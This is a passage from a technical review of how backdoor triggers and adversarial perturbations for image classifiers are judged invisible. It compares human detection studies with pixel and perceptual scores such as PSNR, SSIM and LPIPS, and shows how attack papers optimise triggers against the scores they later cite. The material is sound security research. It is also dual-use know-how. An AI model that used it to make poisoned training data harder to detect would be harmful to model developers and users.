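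Finally, five observers may be unusually sharp or careless, so their average may not reflect what other people would notice. Larger panels are feasible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people, recruited online, judged bird photographs carrying noise designed to mislead a classifier. Participants first saw a clean example and a heavily altered one. The researchers varied the strength of the noise to relate it to what people can detect. The four backdoor papers report results for only one version of each trigger, so a reader can't tell how close each trigger is to becoming visible.

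### Ranking triggers within one study

The design is reasonable for testing whether a new trigger is harder to see than earlier ones, which the inventors of these attacks can say was their aim. Every attack in a study faces the same task, with the same chance level and the same amount of training for the observers. Nguyen and Tran also reported the errors on clean images separately, explaining that people make more mistakes on both kinds of image when they can't tell them apart. Those figures are needed to calculate d′.

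The rankings have held up, as far as anyone has checked. Nguyen and Tran and Wang and colleagues both tested five of the same triggers, and the overall fooling rates put them in the same order:

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wavy stripes | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Blended picture | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Fake reflection | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 28.0% | 30.9% |

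The large gap between WaNet and the other triggers is convincing, and it remains when measured by d′. Small gaps are less reliable. In the first study, the reflection had a slightly higher fooling rate than the patch, but only because testers wrongly flagged 13.1% of the clean images when looking for reflections, compared with 6.1% when looking for patches. By d′, the reflection was easier to detect than the patch (3.12 against 2.91). In the second study, the reflection was harder to detect by both measures.

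A ranking also applies only to the attack strengths the researchers tested, and researchers who propose a new attack choose the settings for its competitors as well as their own. Fainter triggers tend to work less well, as Wang and colleagues found with BppAttack and Nguyen and Tran with WaNet, so a fair comparison would first adjust every trigger to the same attack success rate and then ask people which ones they can see.

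## Scores that measure how much an image has changed

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many papers support a claim of invisibility with image-difference scores, which a program computes from an original image and its altered copy. The same program always gives the same pair of images the same score, whereas a person's judgment can vary with fatigue or suspicion. Because these scores all require the original, they can support at most the fidelity claim.

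### Norms, mean squared error and PSNR

Subtracting the original from the poisoned image leaves a list of changes, δ₁ to δₙ, one for each pixel value. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values, and a colour image of that size has 3,072. The simplest scores, called norms, reduce the list to a single number:

- l0 = the number of changes that are not zero
- l1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- l2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
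- l∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The l0 norm ignores how large the changes are. In the 2019 hidden-text attack by Li and colleagues, 200 characters take up the last binary digits of 1,600 colour values. About half of those digits already match the text by chance, so roughly 800 values change by one level each. The l0 norm is therefore about 800, compared with 27 for a white sticker covering nine colour pixels. The l∞ norm ignores how many values change. The l1 and l2 norms depend on both the number and the size of the changes, but a few large changes can give the same total as many small ones. The l2 norm squares each change, so large changes count for more than they do in l1.

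Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts it to decibels:

MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels (dB). The square root of the MSE gives the typical change in brightness levels, which is about 10 at a PSNR of 28 dB and about 2.5 at 40 dB.

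None of these formulas accounts for where the changes are. Suppose someone alters a 32×32 greyscale image in one of two ways. The first changes each pixel in a 3×3 patch by 128 levels and leaves the rest alone. The second randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 12 levels.

| Score | 3×3 patch, 128 levels | Every pixel, ±12 levels |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 9 | 1,024 |
| l1 | 1,152 | 12,288 |
| l2 | 384 | 384 |
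| l∞ | 128 | 12 |
| MSE | 144 | 144 |
| PSNR | 26.5 dB | 26.5 dB |

One image has a hard-edged square patch and the other has fine noise all over, but both have the same l2, MSE and PSNR scores. The patch is the smaller change under l0 and l1, while the noise is smaller under l∞.

Pixel scores can also exaggerate a change. If a photograph of a striped shirt is shifted one pixel to the left, dark stripes land where light ones were, so many pixel values change a lot, although few people would notice the shift.

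### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small blocks of the two images. For a block x of the original and the matching block y of the copy, it multiplies three factors:

luminance = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)

contrast = (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)

structure = (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

In these formulas, μ is a block's average brightness and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the brightness varies within the block. The covariance, σₓᵧ, measures how much the brightness of the two blocks varies together. The constants, which prevent division by zero, are about 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3 with the settings Li and colleagues give for ordinary images. Each factor is 1 for identical blocks, and the SSIM of the whole image is the average of the blocks' scores.

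SSIM can give different scores to changes that have the same PSNR. The following three changes all have an MSE of 144. Raising every pixel by 12 levels in a block with an average brightness of 100 leaves contrast and structure untouched, and the block scores 0.994. Random changes of ±12 levels in a uniform block, such as a patch of clear sky, score about 0.29. The same noise scores about 0.97 in a block of gravel whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50. The lower score for sky is at least in the right direction, since noise is easier to see on a plain background.

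The averaging hides small patches, however. If the program divides a 32×32 image into 16 blocks and the patch sits inside one of them, the other 15 score 1. Even if the patch's block scores 0, the image scores 0.94. SSIM is also insensitive to uniform changes in brightness, and a program that converts both images to grey first will miss colour changes that don't affect brightness.

### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. The network is usually one that researchers trained to classify photographs. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, called features, which respond to things like edges and textures. LPIPS takes the difference between the two images' features, weights it, squares it and averages over positions:

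LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₕ𝓌 − ŷₗₕ𝓌) ‖₂²

The outer sum runs over layers l, each with a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions. The hats mark features scaled to a standard length, and ⊙ multiplies each feature difference by its own weight. The LPIPS weights were chosen to fit people's judgements about which of two distorted images was closer to an original. Identical images score 0.

LPIPS misses any change that doesn't affect the network's features, and nobody can tell from the formula which changes those are. It also has no natural unit, so an LPIPS of 0.1 can't be converted to a number of brightness levels the way a PSNR can.

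### Six triggers and five scores

Tajalli and colleagues computed these scores for all ten of their attacks. The table shows the scores for six of these attacks on CIFAR-10, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Grond adds faint computed noise, and DFST restyles the whole picture.

| Trigger | l1 | l∞ | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 13.2 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
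| DFBA (patch) | 13.5 | 0.844 | 25.3 | 0.992 | 0.0017 |
| WaNet (warp) | 46.5 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| Grond (noise) | 87.6 | 0.035 | 30.7 | 0.934 | 0.0029 |
| Blend (second picture) | 230 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| DFST (style filter) | 487 | 0.489 | 14.0 | 0.719 | 0.165 |

The least noticeable of the six would be BadNets by l1, Grond by l∞, WaNet by PSNR, and DFBA by both SSIM and LPIPS. An author could therefore cite a standard score to call any of these four the stealthiest.

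The visible BadNets patch and the WaNet warp have almost the same LPIPS, at 0.0044 and 0.0043. Their PSNRs differ by nearly 6 decibels, which means the patch has almost four times the mean squared error of the warp. Judged by LPIPS alone, a bright square in the corner would seem as hard to see as a slight warp.

The two patches have the lowest l1 of the six and the highest l∞. The l1 norm depends on the total change, so it is usually low for triggers that cover little of the image. A 3×3 patch covers about one pixel in 114 of a 32×32 image, so its l1 is lower than that of a change spread over the whole image unless the patch changes its pixels at least 114 times as much. Even turning nine black pixels white gives a lower l1 than changing every pixel by 3 levels. The l∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so it is lower for triggers that are faint everywhere, however much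 of the image they cover.

The same two triggers score worst on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Across all their tests, Tajalli and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.69 between pairs of image-difference scores on the same data set (1 would mean identical rankings). That average includes some pairs whose rankings have to agree, such as MSE and PSNR. The main exception was l∞, which sometimes ranked attacks in the opposite order to the other scores.

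### No agreed pass mark

To turn a score into a certificate, someone has to decide how good is good enough. Attack papers use a variety of limits, usually without testing them on people. *IU* calls its trigger minimally visible at 28 dB, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* treats LPIPS values above 0.5 as perceptible. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, describe an attack on models that learn from unlabelled images. They require an SSIM of at least 0.95 before training counts as complete, and they penalise any pixel change above 8 levels out of 255. Applying these limits to the CIFAR-10 scores of a visible patch and a warp gives contradictory verdicts:

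| Limit | Source | BadNets patch | WaNet warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR at least 28 dB | *IU* | fails | passes |
| SSIM at least 0.95 | Wang, Hasan and colleagues | passes | passes |
| LPIPS at most 0.5 | *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | passes | passes |
| l∞ at most 8/255 | Wang, Hasan and colleagues | fails | fails |

Limits on the same score also vary. Li and colleagues optimised a noise trigger to keep its l∞ small and tried stopping points from 0.11 to 0.15, presumably fractions of the brightness range. These are about four times the limit in *DSBA*.

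*IU* sets its default PSNR limit at 30 dB because most earlier attacks described as invisible scored between 26 and 34 dB. That range comes from attackers' own claims, so it can't show what people can see, and some visible triggers fall inside it. For example, Tajalli and colleagues measured 26.5 dB for the visible BadNets patch on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs 64 pixels wide.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* takes its LPIPS limit from *R-LPIPS*, by Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), who credit a 2021 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, the 2021 results imply that people can see the difference between two images with an LPIPS above 0.5. If they are right, an auditor could reject triggers that score above 0.5. But it doesn't follow that people can't see differences that score below 0.5, which an auditor would need to know to certify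 a trigger as invisible.

The first statement is also doubtful, because the limit can reject a change that is hard to see. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for changes that would raise LPIPS as much as possible while altering no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. They describe changes of that size as nearly imperceptible, yet almost every image they tried scored above 0.5.

Even *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* doesn't apply the limit consistently. It describes the triggers of an attack called Input-Aware, which computes a new pattern for each image, as perceptible distortions. On CIFAR-10, those triggers have an LPIPS of 0.236, well within the limit, but an SSIM of 0.014, about as low as for two unrelated pictures. The paper counts its own triggers as stealthy because their LPIPS is below 0.29, although their SSIM is only between 0.16 and 0.27.

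### Why the same trigger gets different scores

The size of the image affects the scores. DFBA's patch covers the same number of pixels in every picture, so on a larger picture the MSE averages the same total change over more pixels. If the width grows from 32 to 80 pixels, PSNR should rise by 20·log₁₀(80/32), or about 8 decibels. Tajalli and colleagues measured 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 and 33.1 dB on Imagenette at 80 pixels, which matches the formula. By the same calculation, the same patch would score about 42 dB on a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet models, and would pass every PSNR limit mentioned so far.

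The BadNets patch, by contrast, grows with the image in these tests, and its PSNR stays between 25.6 and 26.5 dB on all four data sets. But its LPIPS is about nine times as high on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so an LPIPS limit tested on one image size would need to be tested again on another.

LPIPS also depends on the network that supplies the features. Li and colleagues used VGG, while *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* both used the older AlexNet. An LPIPS score is incomplete without the network's name, and even the name may not be enough. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* reports 0.0044 and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports 0.018. The first paper also scores the blended picture eleven times as high as the patch, while the second gives them almost the same score (0.019 and 0.018). Differences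 in how the teams resized or rescaled their images before computing the score might explain these results.

The reported scores for WaNet differ even more. Wang, Hasan and colleagues list it at 15.3 dB in the table that compares it with their own attack, whereas Tajalli and colleagues measured 31.5 dB on CIFAR-10. The lower figure implies about 42 times the mean squared error. A stronger warp or different images could account for some of that, but the two tables give very different impressions of how visible WaNet is.

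A single published score is normally an average over many images, and it depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose a trigger scores 40 dB on nine images and 20 dB on a tenth. Averaging the PSNR values gives 38 dB, but averaging the MSE first and then converting to decibels gives 29.6 dB. A reader can't tell from either figure that one image in ten has a typical change of 25 levels. The lowest score, or the share of images below the limit, would be more useful for deciding whether a trigger is invisible on every image.

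Averages can also leave out data sets on which an attack scores poorly. *DSBA* reports a PSNR of 36.8 dB for its attack in the main results. The supplement covers nine combinations of data sets. For the pair that the paper names as its default, CIFAR-10 for training and STL-10 for testing, the PSNR is 23.2 dB, which is lower than that of the BadNets patch.

The score can depend on whether the author measures it on the training images or on the images later used to activate the backdoor. Adap-Patch, one of ten attacks compared by Tajalli and colleagues, scores 28.7 dB on CIFAR-10 in training and 18.2 dB when the backdoor is activated. It would meet a 28 dB minimum if the author reported only the training score.

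### Optimising a trigger against the score

Image-difference scores are most informative when the attacker has not designed the trigger to score well on them. Several recent attacks train the trigger to do so. In *IU*, the trigger generator is penalised by max(0, p − PSNR), where p is a target the attacker chooses. Once the PSNR reaches p, the penalty is zero and training can concentrate on making the attack succeed. A final PSNR close to p shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence about visibility, because training could use any change that is more visible than its PSNR suggests.

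Scores that played no part in the optimisation can reveal the problem. *IU* compares its trigger with an earlier, visible one called Univ:

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| *IU*, target 28 dB | 28.7 | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| *IU*, target 30 dB | 30.0 | 0.895 | 0.280 |

At the 28 dB target, *IU* beats Univ by more than 9 dB on the score it was trained on but does worse on the other two. It beats Univ on all three scores only at targets of 30 dB or higher.

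In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues train the attack to improve SSIM, l2, l∞ and the similarity of VGG features, which is close to what LPIPS measures. According to their supplement, the program also monitors SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS and two other scores during training and uses them to adjust the weight on stealth. The paper then presents the same five scores as evidence that the trigger is nearly imperceptible.

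An experiment in the paper shows how much of the result comes from this pressure. When the team removed the part of the training objective that contains SSIM and l2, SSIM fell from 0.992 to 0.292 and PSNR from 36.8 to 22.4 dB, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. The optimisation makes the changes smaller, and it may also make them harder to see. The scores can't establish the second effect, because they would also be good if the search had found changes that people notice but that have little effect on the formulas.

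Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising against its scores. They recommend reporting several kinds of measurement and allowing researchers to add new ones. This makes gaming harder, though an attacker can add each new score to the training objective once it is public.

### Scores that resist manipulation

Learned scores are especially easy to manipulate because they depend on neural networks, whose outputs can change sharply after tiny changes to an image. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this by using scores to choose which of two images was more like a third. A choice counted as correct if it matched people's choice. A score built on a network called DINO gave the correct choice 90.2% of the time, but only 1.1% of the time after an attacker changed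 the third image by at most 4 levels per pixel. Accuracy fell to zero for scores built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions.

Their remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attacker has already manipulated. After this training, the DINO score got 72.2% of its answers right under the same attack, and it did slightly better than before when there was no attack. The protection was much weaker on BAPPS, a collection of small image patches with distortions such as blur and noise, where the retrained score fell from 74.4% to 23.7% under attack. BAPPS is closer to the trigger problem because it compares distorted pictures with their originals, while the first test used pictures that differed in things like pose and the number of objects.

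In these attacks, small changes to an image made the score wrong. The danger for a certificate of invisibility is the opposite, that an obvious change gets a small score. Croce and colleagues also showed that this can happen, by adjusting the pixels of a plain grey image until its CLIP features closely matched those of a photograph. The result looked like meaningless noise, yet a score based on those features would show almost no difference from the photograph. When they repeated this with an adversarially trained CLIP, the image came to resemble the photograph, which suggests that such networks are harder to fool in this direction as well.

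Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a better attack. LipSim, a later score by Ghazanfari and colleagues, does come with one. It uses a network g that can never move two images further apart than they already are:

‖g(x) − g(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − y‖₂

If the score is the distance between g(x) and g(y), then changing either image by an l2 distance of ε changes the score by at most ε, whatever method the attacker uses. Croce and colleagues describe LipSim as the first perceptual score with certified robustness, but found it agrees with people noticeably less often than the best ordinary scores.

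The guarantee also ensures only that a small change in pixels can't produce a large score. A visible change could still produce a small score. For example, a score that gave zero for every pair of images would satisfy the inequality. Because the limit depends on l2, it is the same for the 3×3 patch and the ±12 noise, which both have an l2 of 384.

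## Do the scores predict what people notice?

An image-difference score is good evidence of invisibility only if it predicts what people notice. To check this, researchers can compute scores for a set of altered images, show the same images to people and compare the results. Liu and colleagues did so in 2022, in what they describe as the first large-scale study of whether attacks on image classifiers are as stealthy as their inventors claim.

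### Twenty attacks and 30,369 judgements

The researchers rebuilt 10 published backdoor attacks and 10 published evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a model that has no backdoor. Variants brought the total to 23 settings, which they ran on six data sets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, ImageNet and three collections of digits. For each setting on each data set, they made 1,000 altered images and computed 24 scores.

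They then sent 20-item questionnaires to senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions. Within six weeks they had 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements. These were split almost evenly between three conditions, in which students saw an image with the original, with three clean examples or with neither. Students who had the original said whether the two images looked identical, and a tenth of the pairs were identical. The others judged single images as benign or suspicious.

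| What students could compare with | Detection rate, all attacks | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 28.5% |
| Three other clean images | 62.2% | 12.46% | 17.8% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% | 32.6% |

The fidelity claim does not hold for most of these attacks. Students noticed 17 attacks more than 70% of the time when shown the original alongside, and 11 of those more than 85% of the time. They did this quickly, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs.

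Students noticed patches most often, on average 92.7% of the time when they saw the image beside the original and 89.0% after they saw three clean examples. They noticed the faint noise of evasion attacks 62.0% and 49.4% of the time under the same two conditions. They noticed noise more often when it served as a backdoor trigger, 70% to 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor's noise has to be strong enough for the model to learn it as a feature, whereas an evasion attack only has to exploit weaknesses the model already has.

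Students noticed the Instagram filter Nashville 98.6% of the time when the filtered image was beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time in the other two conditions.

These averages cover only attacks from 2021 or earlier. People did no better than chance at detecting three later attacks, BppAttack, INACTIVE and InvLBA, in tests run by the attacks' inventors. But each test covered few attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well scores predict human judgement in general.

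### Inspectors with nothing to compare

Liu and colleagues expected the students without examples to do worst, but those students caught more altered images than the students who had seen some examples. They conclude that this refutes the common claim that people who don't know the data set are more likely to miss altered images. They also note that the students without examples flagged images more aggressively, but they don't correct for it.

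The sensitivity d′ makes that correction:

- with three clean images: z(0.622) − z(0.1246) ≈ 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46
- with nothing: z(0.679) − z(0.2370) ≈ 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18

So the students without examples were worse at telling altered images from clean ones. In a two-alternative forced choice, these values predict 80% correct answers for them and 85% for the students with examples. If the students with examples had been equally ready to accuse, and had flagged 23.7% of the clean images, they would have caught about 77% of the altered ones. (The formula doesn't apply to the first condition, where students compared two images instead of judging one.)

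An auditor would benefit from looking at a few clean examples first. At these rates, this would prevent about 1,120 false alarms in every 10,000 clean images, but the auditor would miss six more altered images in every hundred. Examples probably help most with images that look odd even when unaltered. On MNIST-M, which shows digits on photographic backgrounds, they cut the false-alarm rate from 48.8% to 30.3%. On ImageNet, the rate was below 5.5% in every condition, so examples could not lower it much.

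After the same correction, the Nashville filter's d′ was between 0.7 and 0.9 for students who had seen clean examples, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for those who hadn't. A strong filter can therefore come fairly close to satisfying the chance claim if the inspector doesn't know what the unfiltered photographs look like.

### Why WaNet did so much better here

For students who had seen clean examples, WaNet's d′ was 0.23, which predicts 56% correct answers in a forced choice. Without examples, d′ was 0.27. Nguyen and Tran's testers had reached 1.23, which predicts 81% correct, so WaNet was much harder to detect in the independent study than in its inventors' test.

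The most obvious difference is what people knew. Nguyen and Tran's testers were looking for one kind of change at a time, whereas the students saw images from any of 23 settings and had no particular reason to check whether a circle was perfectly round. The testers' set also included the original of each sign, while the students' examples were different pictures.

The pictures probably mattered too. Only some of the students' images were traffic signs, and Liu and colleagues found WaNet harder to notice on larger images. The students spent a median of just 66 seconds on 20 pictures. The warp they saw may also have been slightly weaker, since its PSNR averaged 33.6 dB, compared with the 31.5 dB that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

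Part of the gap may come from the calculation. The 12.46% false-alarm rate is an average over data sets on which students behaved very differently, and this kind of pooling usually lowers d′.

The study can't separate these causes, but the results for colour filters suggest that knowledge and access to originals account for much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' participants, who had both, caught far more filtered images than the students did. Both WaNet figures can be right, one for an inspector looking for a warp and the other for someone making a quick general check. Even the students sometimes noticed the warp when they saw the original alongside, calling WaNet images different more than five times as often as they did identical copies.

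### Which scores agreed with the students

All attacks in one condition share the same false-alarm rate, so ranking them by detection rate gives the same order as ranking them by d′. The comparison with scores therefore doesn't depend on how readily students flagged images.

The table shows rank correlations between scores and detection rates. The signs for PSNR and SSIM are reversed so that a higher value means closer agreement with the students. SAM, which comes from satellite image analysis, measures the angle between the two images' colour values.

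| Score | All attacks, with original | All attacks, with other clean images | All attacks, with nothing | Noise only, with other clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| l2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| l∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

When students could see the original, 11 of the 24 scores had a correlation above 0.7, which Liu and colleagues count as strong. In the other two conditions, where students never saw the original, no correlation exceeded 0.7.

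A trigger with worse scores can be harder for people to notice. The Nashville filter scores worse than a square patch on PSNR (12.6 against 19.0 dB), SSIM (0.722 against 0.874) and LPIPS (0.083 against 0.072). Yet students who saw single images flagged the square about 99% of the time and the filter at most 39% of the time.

With only 23 settings, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8. The small differences between LPIPS, SAM and PSNR are therefore no reason to prefer one of them.

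For the 12 settings that use noise, all the scores except l∞ were good predictors of what students noticed, even when the students had no original to compare against. The l∞ score was useless here, probably because most of the evasion attacks had the same limit of 8 levels per pixel. Liu and colleagues report weak correlations within the other types of attack, but they tested only five patches, and students noticed nearly all of them, which left little variation to predict.

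### Testing the pass marks

Every attack that Liu and colleagues tested would have fallen within the LPIPS limit of 0.5 used in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. The highest average LPIPS in their study was 0.122, for a watermark that students noticed 98.7% of the time when the image was shown beside the original. The limit does exclude one trigger measured in *Removing the Trigger*, Input-Aware on Tiny-ImageNet, which scored 0.591.

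The default limit in *IU*, a PSNR of at least 30 dB, is little better at predicting what people notice. All nine evasion attacks that use noise meet it on average, but students noticed them in 62% of pairs.

Raising the PSNR limit doesn't solve the problem. DeepFool, an evasion attack, averages 41.0 dB, and students noticed it more often than WaNet, which averages 33.6 dB. Any limit low enough for WaNet to pass would therefore also let a more noticeable attack pass. Only the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, would pass a limit above 41 dB. Students still noticed it in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 5.23% for identical images.

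DeepFool's average also hides much larger changes in some images. Averaging the mean squared error first gives 34.2 dB instead of 41.0.

### Image size and content

The scores hardly varied between the six data sets, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the choice of data set did not significantly affect the scores. It did have a large effect on what people noticed. Small patches, blended pictures and warps were harder to notice on ImageNet photographs than on smaller pictures. So was noise, because the photographs are full of detail. On synthetic digits with plain backgrounds, students were suspicious of most attacks, whatever the type of change.

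The same trigger can therefore have similar scores on two data sets but be much easier to see on one of them. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) illustrates this with the blended Hello Kitty cartoon, which is easy to find in photographs with large white areas but fades into complex backgrounds. An attacker who can choose which images to poison can pick ones that hide the trigger, so a test on randomly chosen images may overstate how visible it will be in practice.

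### Laboratory and online tests of faint noise

Much of the other evidence comes from evasion attacks. Their noise has a different purpose from a trigger's, but the observer's task is the same.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested noise under much stricter conditions than a questionnaire allows, following International Telecommunication Union recommendations on things like lighting and viewing distance. They made 360 altered images by applying six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. Eighteen people whose eyesight had been checked compared the altered images with the originals and rated each change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

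The paper states that norms such as l2 and l∞ don't correlate with human judgement. Its results contradict this for l2, which had a rank correlation of 0.958 with the average ratings. PSNR had the same correlation because it is calculated from l2 and all the images were the same size. SSIM reached 0.939, and MAD, the best score, reached 0.973. Only l∞ correlated poorly, at 0.645.

These correlations are higher than those in the student study partly because the test was easier. All the attacks used noise, at strengths ranging from invisible to very annoying, and one attack's strongest setting was 200 times its weakest. Almost any score can rank such extremes correctly. Certifying invisibility depends on the boundary between ratings 5 and 4, where even a small error matters. Even after the researchers fitted a curve to the data, predictions from PSNR differed from the average rating by about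 0.36 of a grade.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked participants to strengthen a change one step at a time and stop when the image became just noticeably different from the original. The researchers kept the results of 42 of the 68 participants, excluding those who missed an obvious change in control trials.

Their argument against norms covers the whole family at once. A p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. If an attacker changes s pixel values by a levels each, then

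p-norm = (s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

A p-norm does not depend on where the changed pixels are, so if one determined what people notice, two changes with the same s would become noticeable at the same a. On a photograph of a cat, the researchers altered 288 red values, either around the eyes or scattered at random. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered change at 62. No choice of p can account for that difference, although p = 3 fitted the data best overall.

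On the same cat image, the median participant needed a change of 35 levels to notice a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, but only 12 levels to notice a square of 101 by 101 pixels. On an image 299 pixels wide, these changes have PSNRs of 46.9 and 36.0 dB. A pass mark of 40 dB would accept the small rectangle at 77 levels, more than twice what the median participant needed to see it, but reject the large square at 8 levels, which that participant couldn't see.

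This test probably made people unusually sensitive, because they watched the change grow and could return to the original. It also used only three photographs. But the problem with concentrated changes appears elsewhere too. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which collected 39,680 ratings from 775 people, reports that root mean squared error doesn't reflect the damage done by small, concentrated distortions. People in that study who compared an image with itself gave an average rating of 4.49 out of 5, so a rating slightly below 5 doesn't show that a change is visible.

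Even l∞ is informative when researchers vary only the strength of one kind of noise on one kind of picture. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people judged bird photographs with noise of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels per pixel. They nearly always missed the weakest noise, but identified a majority of the noisy images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. Liu and colleagues likewise concluded that 8 levels over a whole image is too strong to go unnoticed. Wang, Hasan and colleagues used the same 8-level limit to train the trigger in *DSBA*.

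Noise can be faint enough to miss. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, showed 50 people pairs of images in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. At the weakest noise level, people were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They got 97.4% right when the two images were obviously different, so they were paying attention. The noise had a smaller l2 norm than the change from turning a single black pixel white, and on an image 224 pixels wide it would score about 52 dB. But each image appeared for only a tenth of a second, so the result doesn't show that people would miss the noise if they had time to look.

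### Changes of colour and redrawn pictures

The largest recent study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), tested six evasion attacks that don't try to stay close to the original image. Three change the colours of ImageNet photographs, and three redraw them with an image generator. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without the originals for comparison.

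The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The attacker therefore has to show that the attack is imperceptible. With too few participants, an ordinary significance test may find no difference and seem to support invisibility, but a study that small would fail to establish it under this criterion.

None of the six attacks scored close to real images. The best, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for real images. Shifting hue and saturation, which Liu and colleagues had also tested, averaged −1.06, against 0.92 for real images. The attacks had to fool a model hardened against small changes, which may have made them more conspicuous than usual. Participants had also seen examples of recoloured and filtered images beforehand, unlike the students who missed the Nashville filter.

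Fazlija and colleagues report that automated scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. NCF, the attack that people found most obvious, came first in a combined ranking of eight measures. From the published figures, the rank correlation between the combined ranking and the human ratings is about −0.55, but with six attacks that could easily be chance. Most of the eight measures compare whole collections of images, so they weren't designed to detect whether a single image looks altered. Only TOPIQ compares each image with its original. Its correlation with the human ratings was about 0.4, which is also too uncertain to mean much.

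### Where scores are useful

The main argument for scores is still that they are cheap and repeatable. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of testing one attack on 50 people at about £215. Human answers can also be worthless. Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but abandoned the attempt because, in 200 questionnaires, workers called identical pairs of images different about as often as completely different pairs.

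AI models that can process images are another cheap substitute. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate all their images for at most about $5 per attack. It rated 95% of the NCF images as modified but only 29% of the AdvPP images, so it was least reliable on the attack that was hardest for people. Newer models may do better.

Scores are most trustworthy when they compare changes of the same type. PSNR or LPIPS can help a developer compare strengths of a noise trigger, or help a researcher choose which strengths to test on people. Scores can also help find the images on which a trigger is most likely to show. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, GMSD, a score that compares the edges in two images, was between 0.03 and 0.08 where the cartoon blended in and close to 0.5 where it stood out against white. The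 paper relies on its authors' own impression of how visible the cartoon was, but a tester could use such a score to make sure a study includes the worst cases as well as typical ones.

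## How image-coding standards test for invisible changes

Engineers who compress images, like the inventors of triggers, ask whether people can see what the software did to the picture. International standards for compression specify how to test this with human viewers, including details that the trigger studies often left open, such as the viewing distance, the time limit and the pass mark.

### The just noticeable difference

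People spot a change more often as it grows, and there is no single size at which it becomes visible. A psychometric curve plots the share of correct answers against the size of the change. In a two-alternative forced choice, the curve starts at 50%, where people are guessing, and climbs towards 100%. A threshold is a point researchers choose on this curve.

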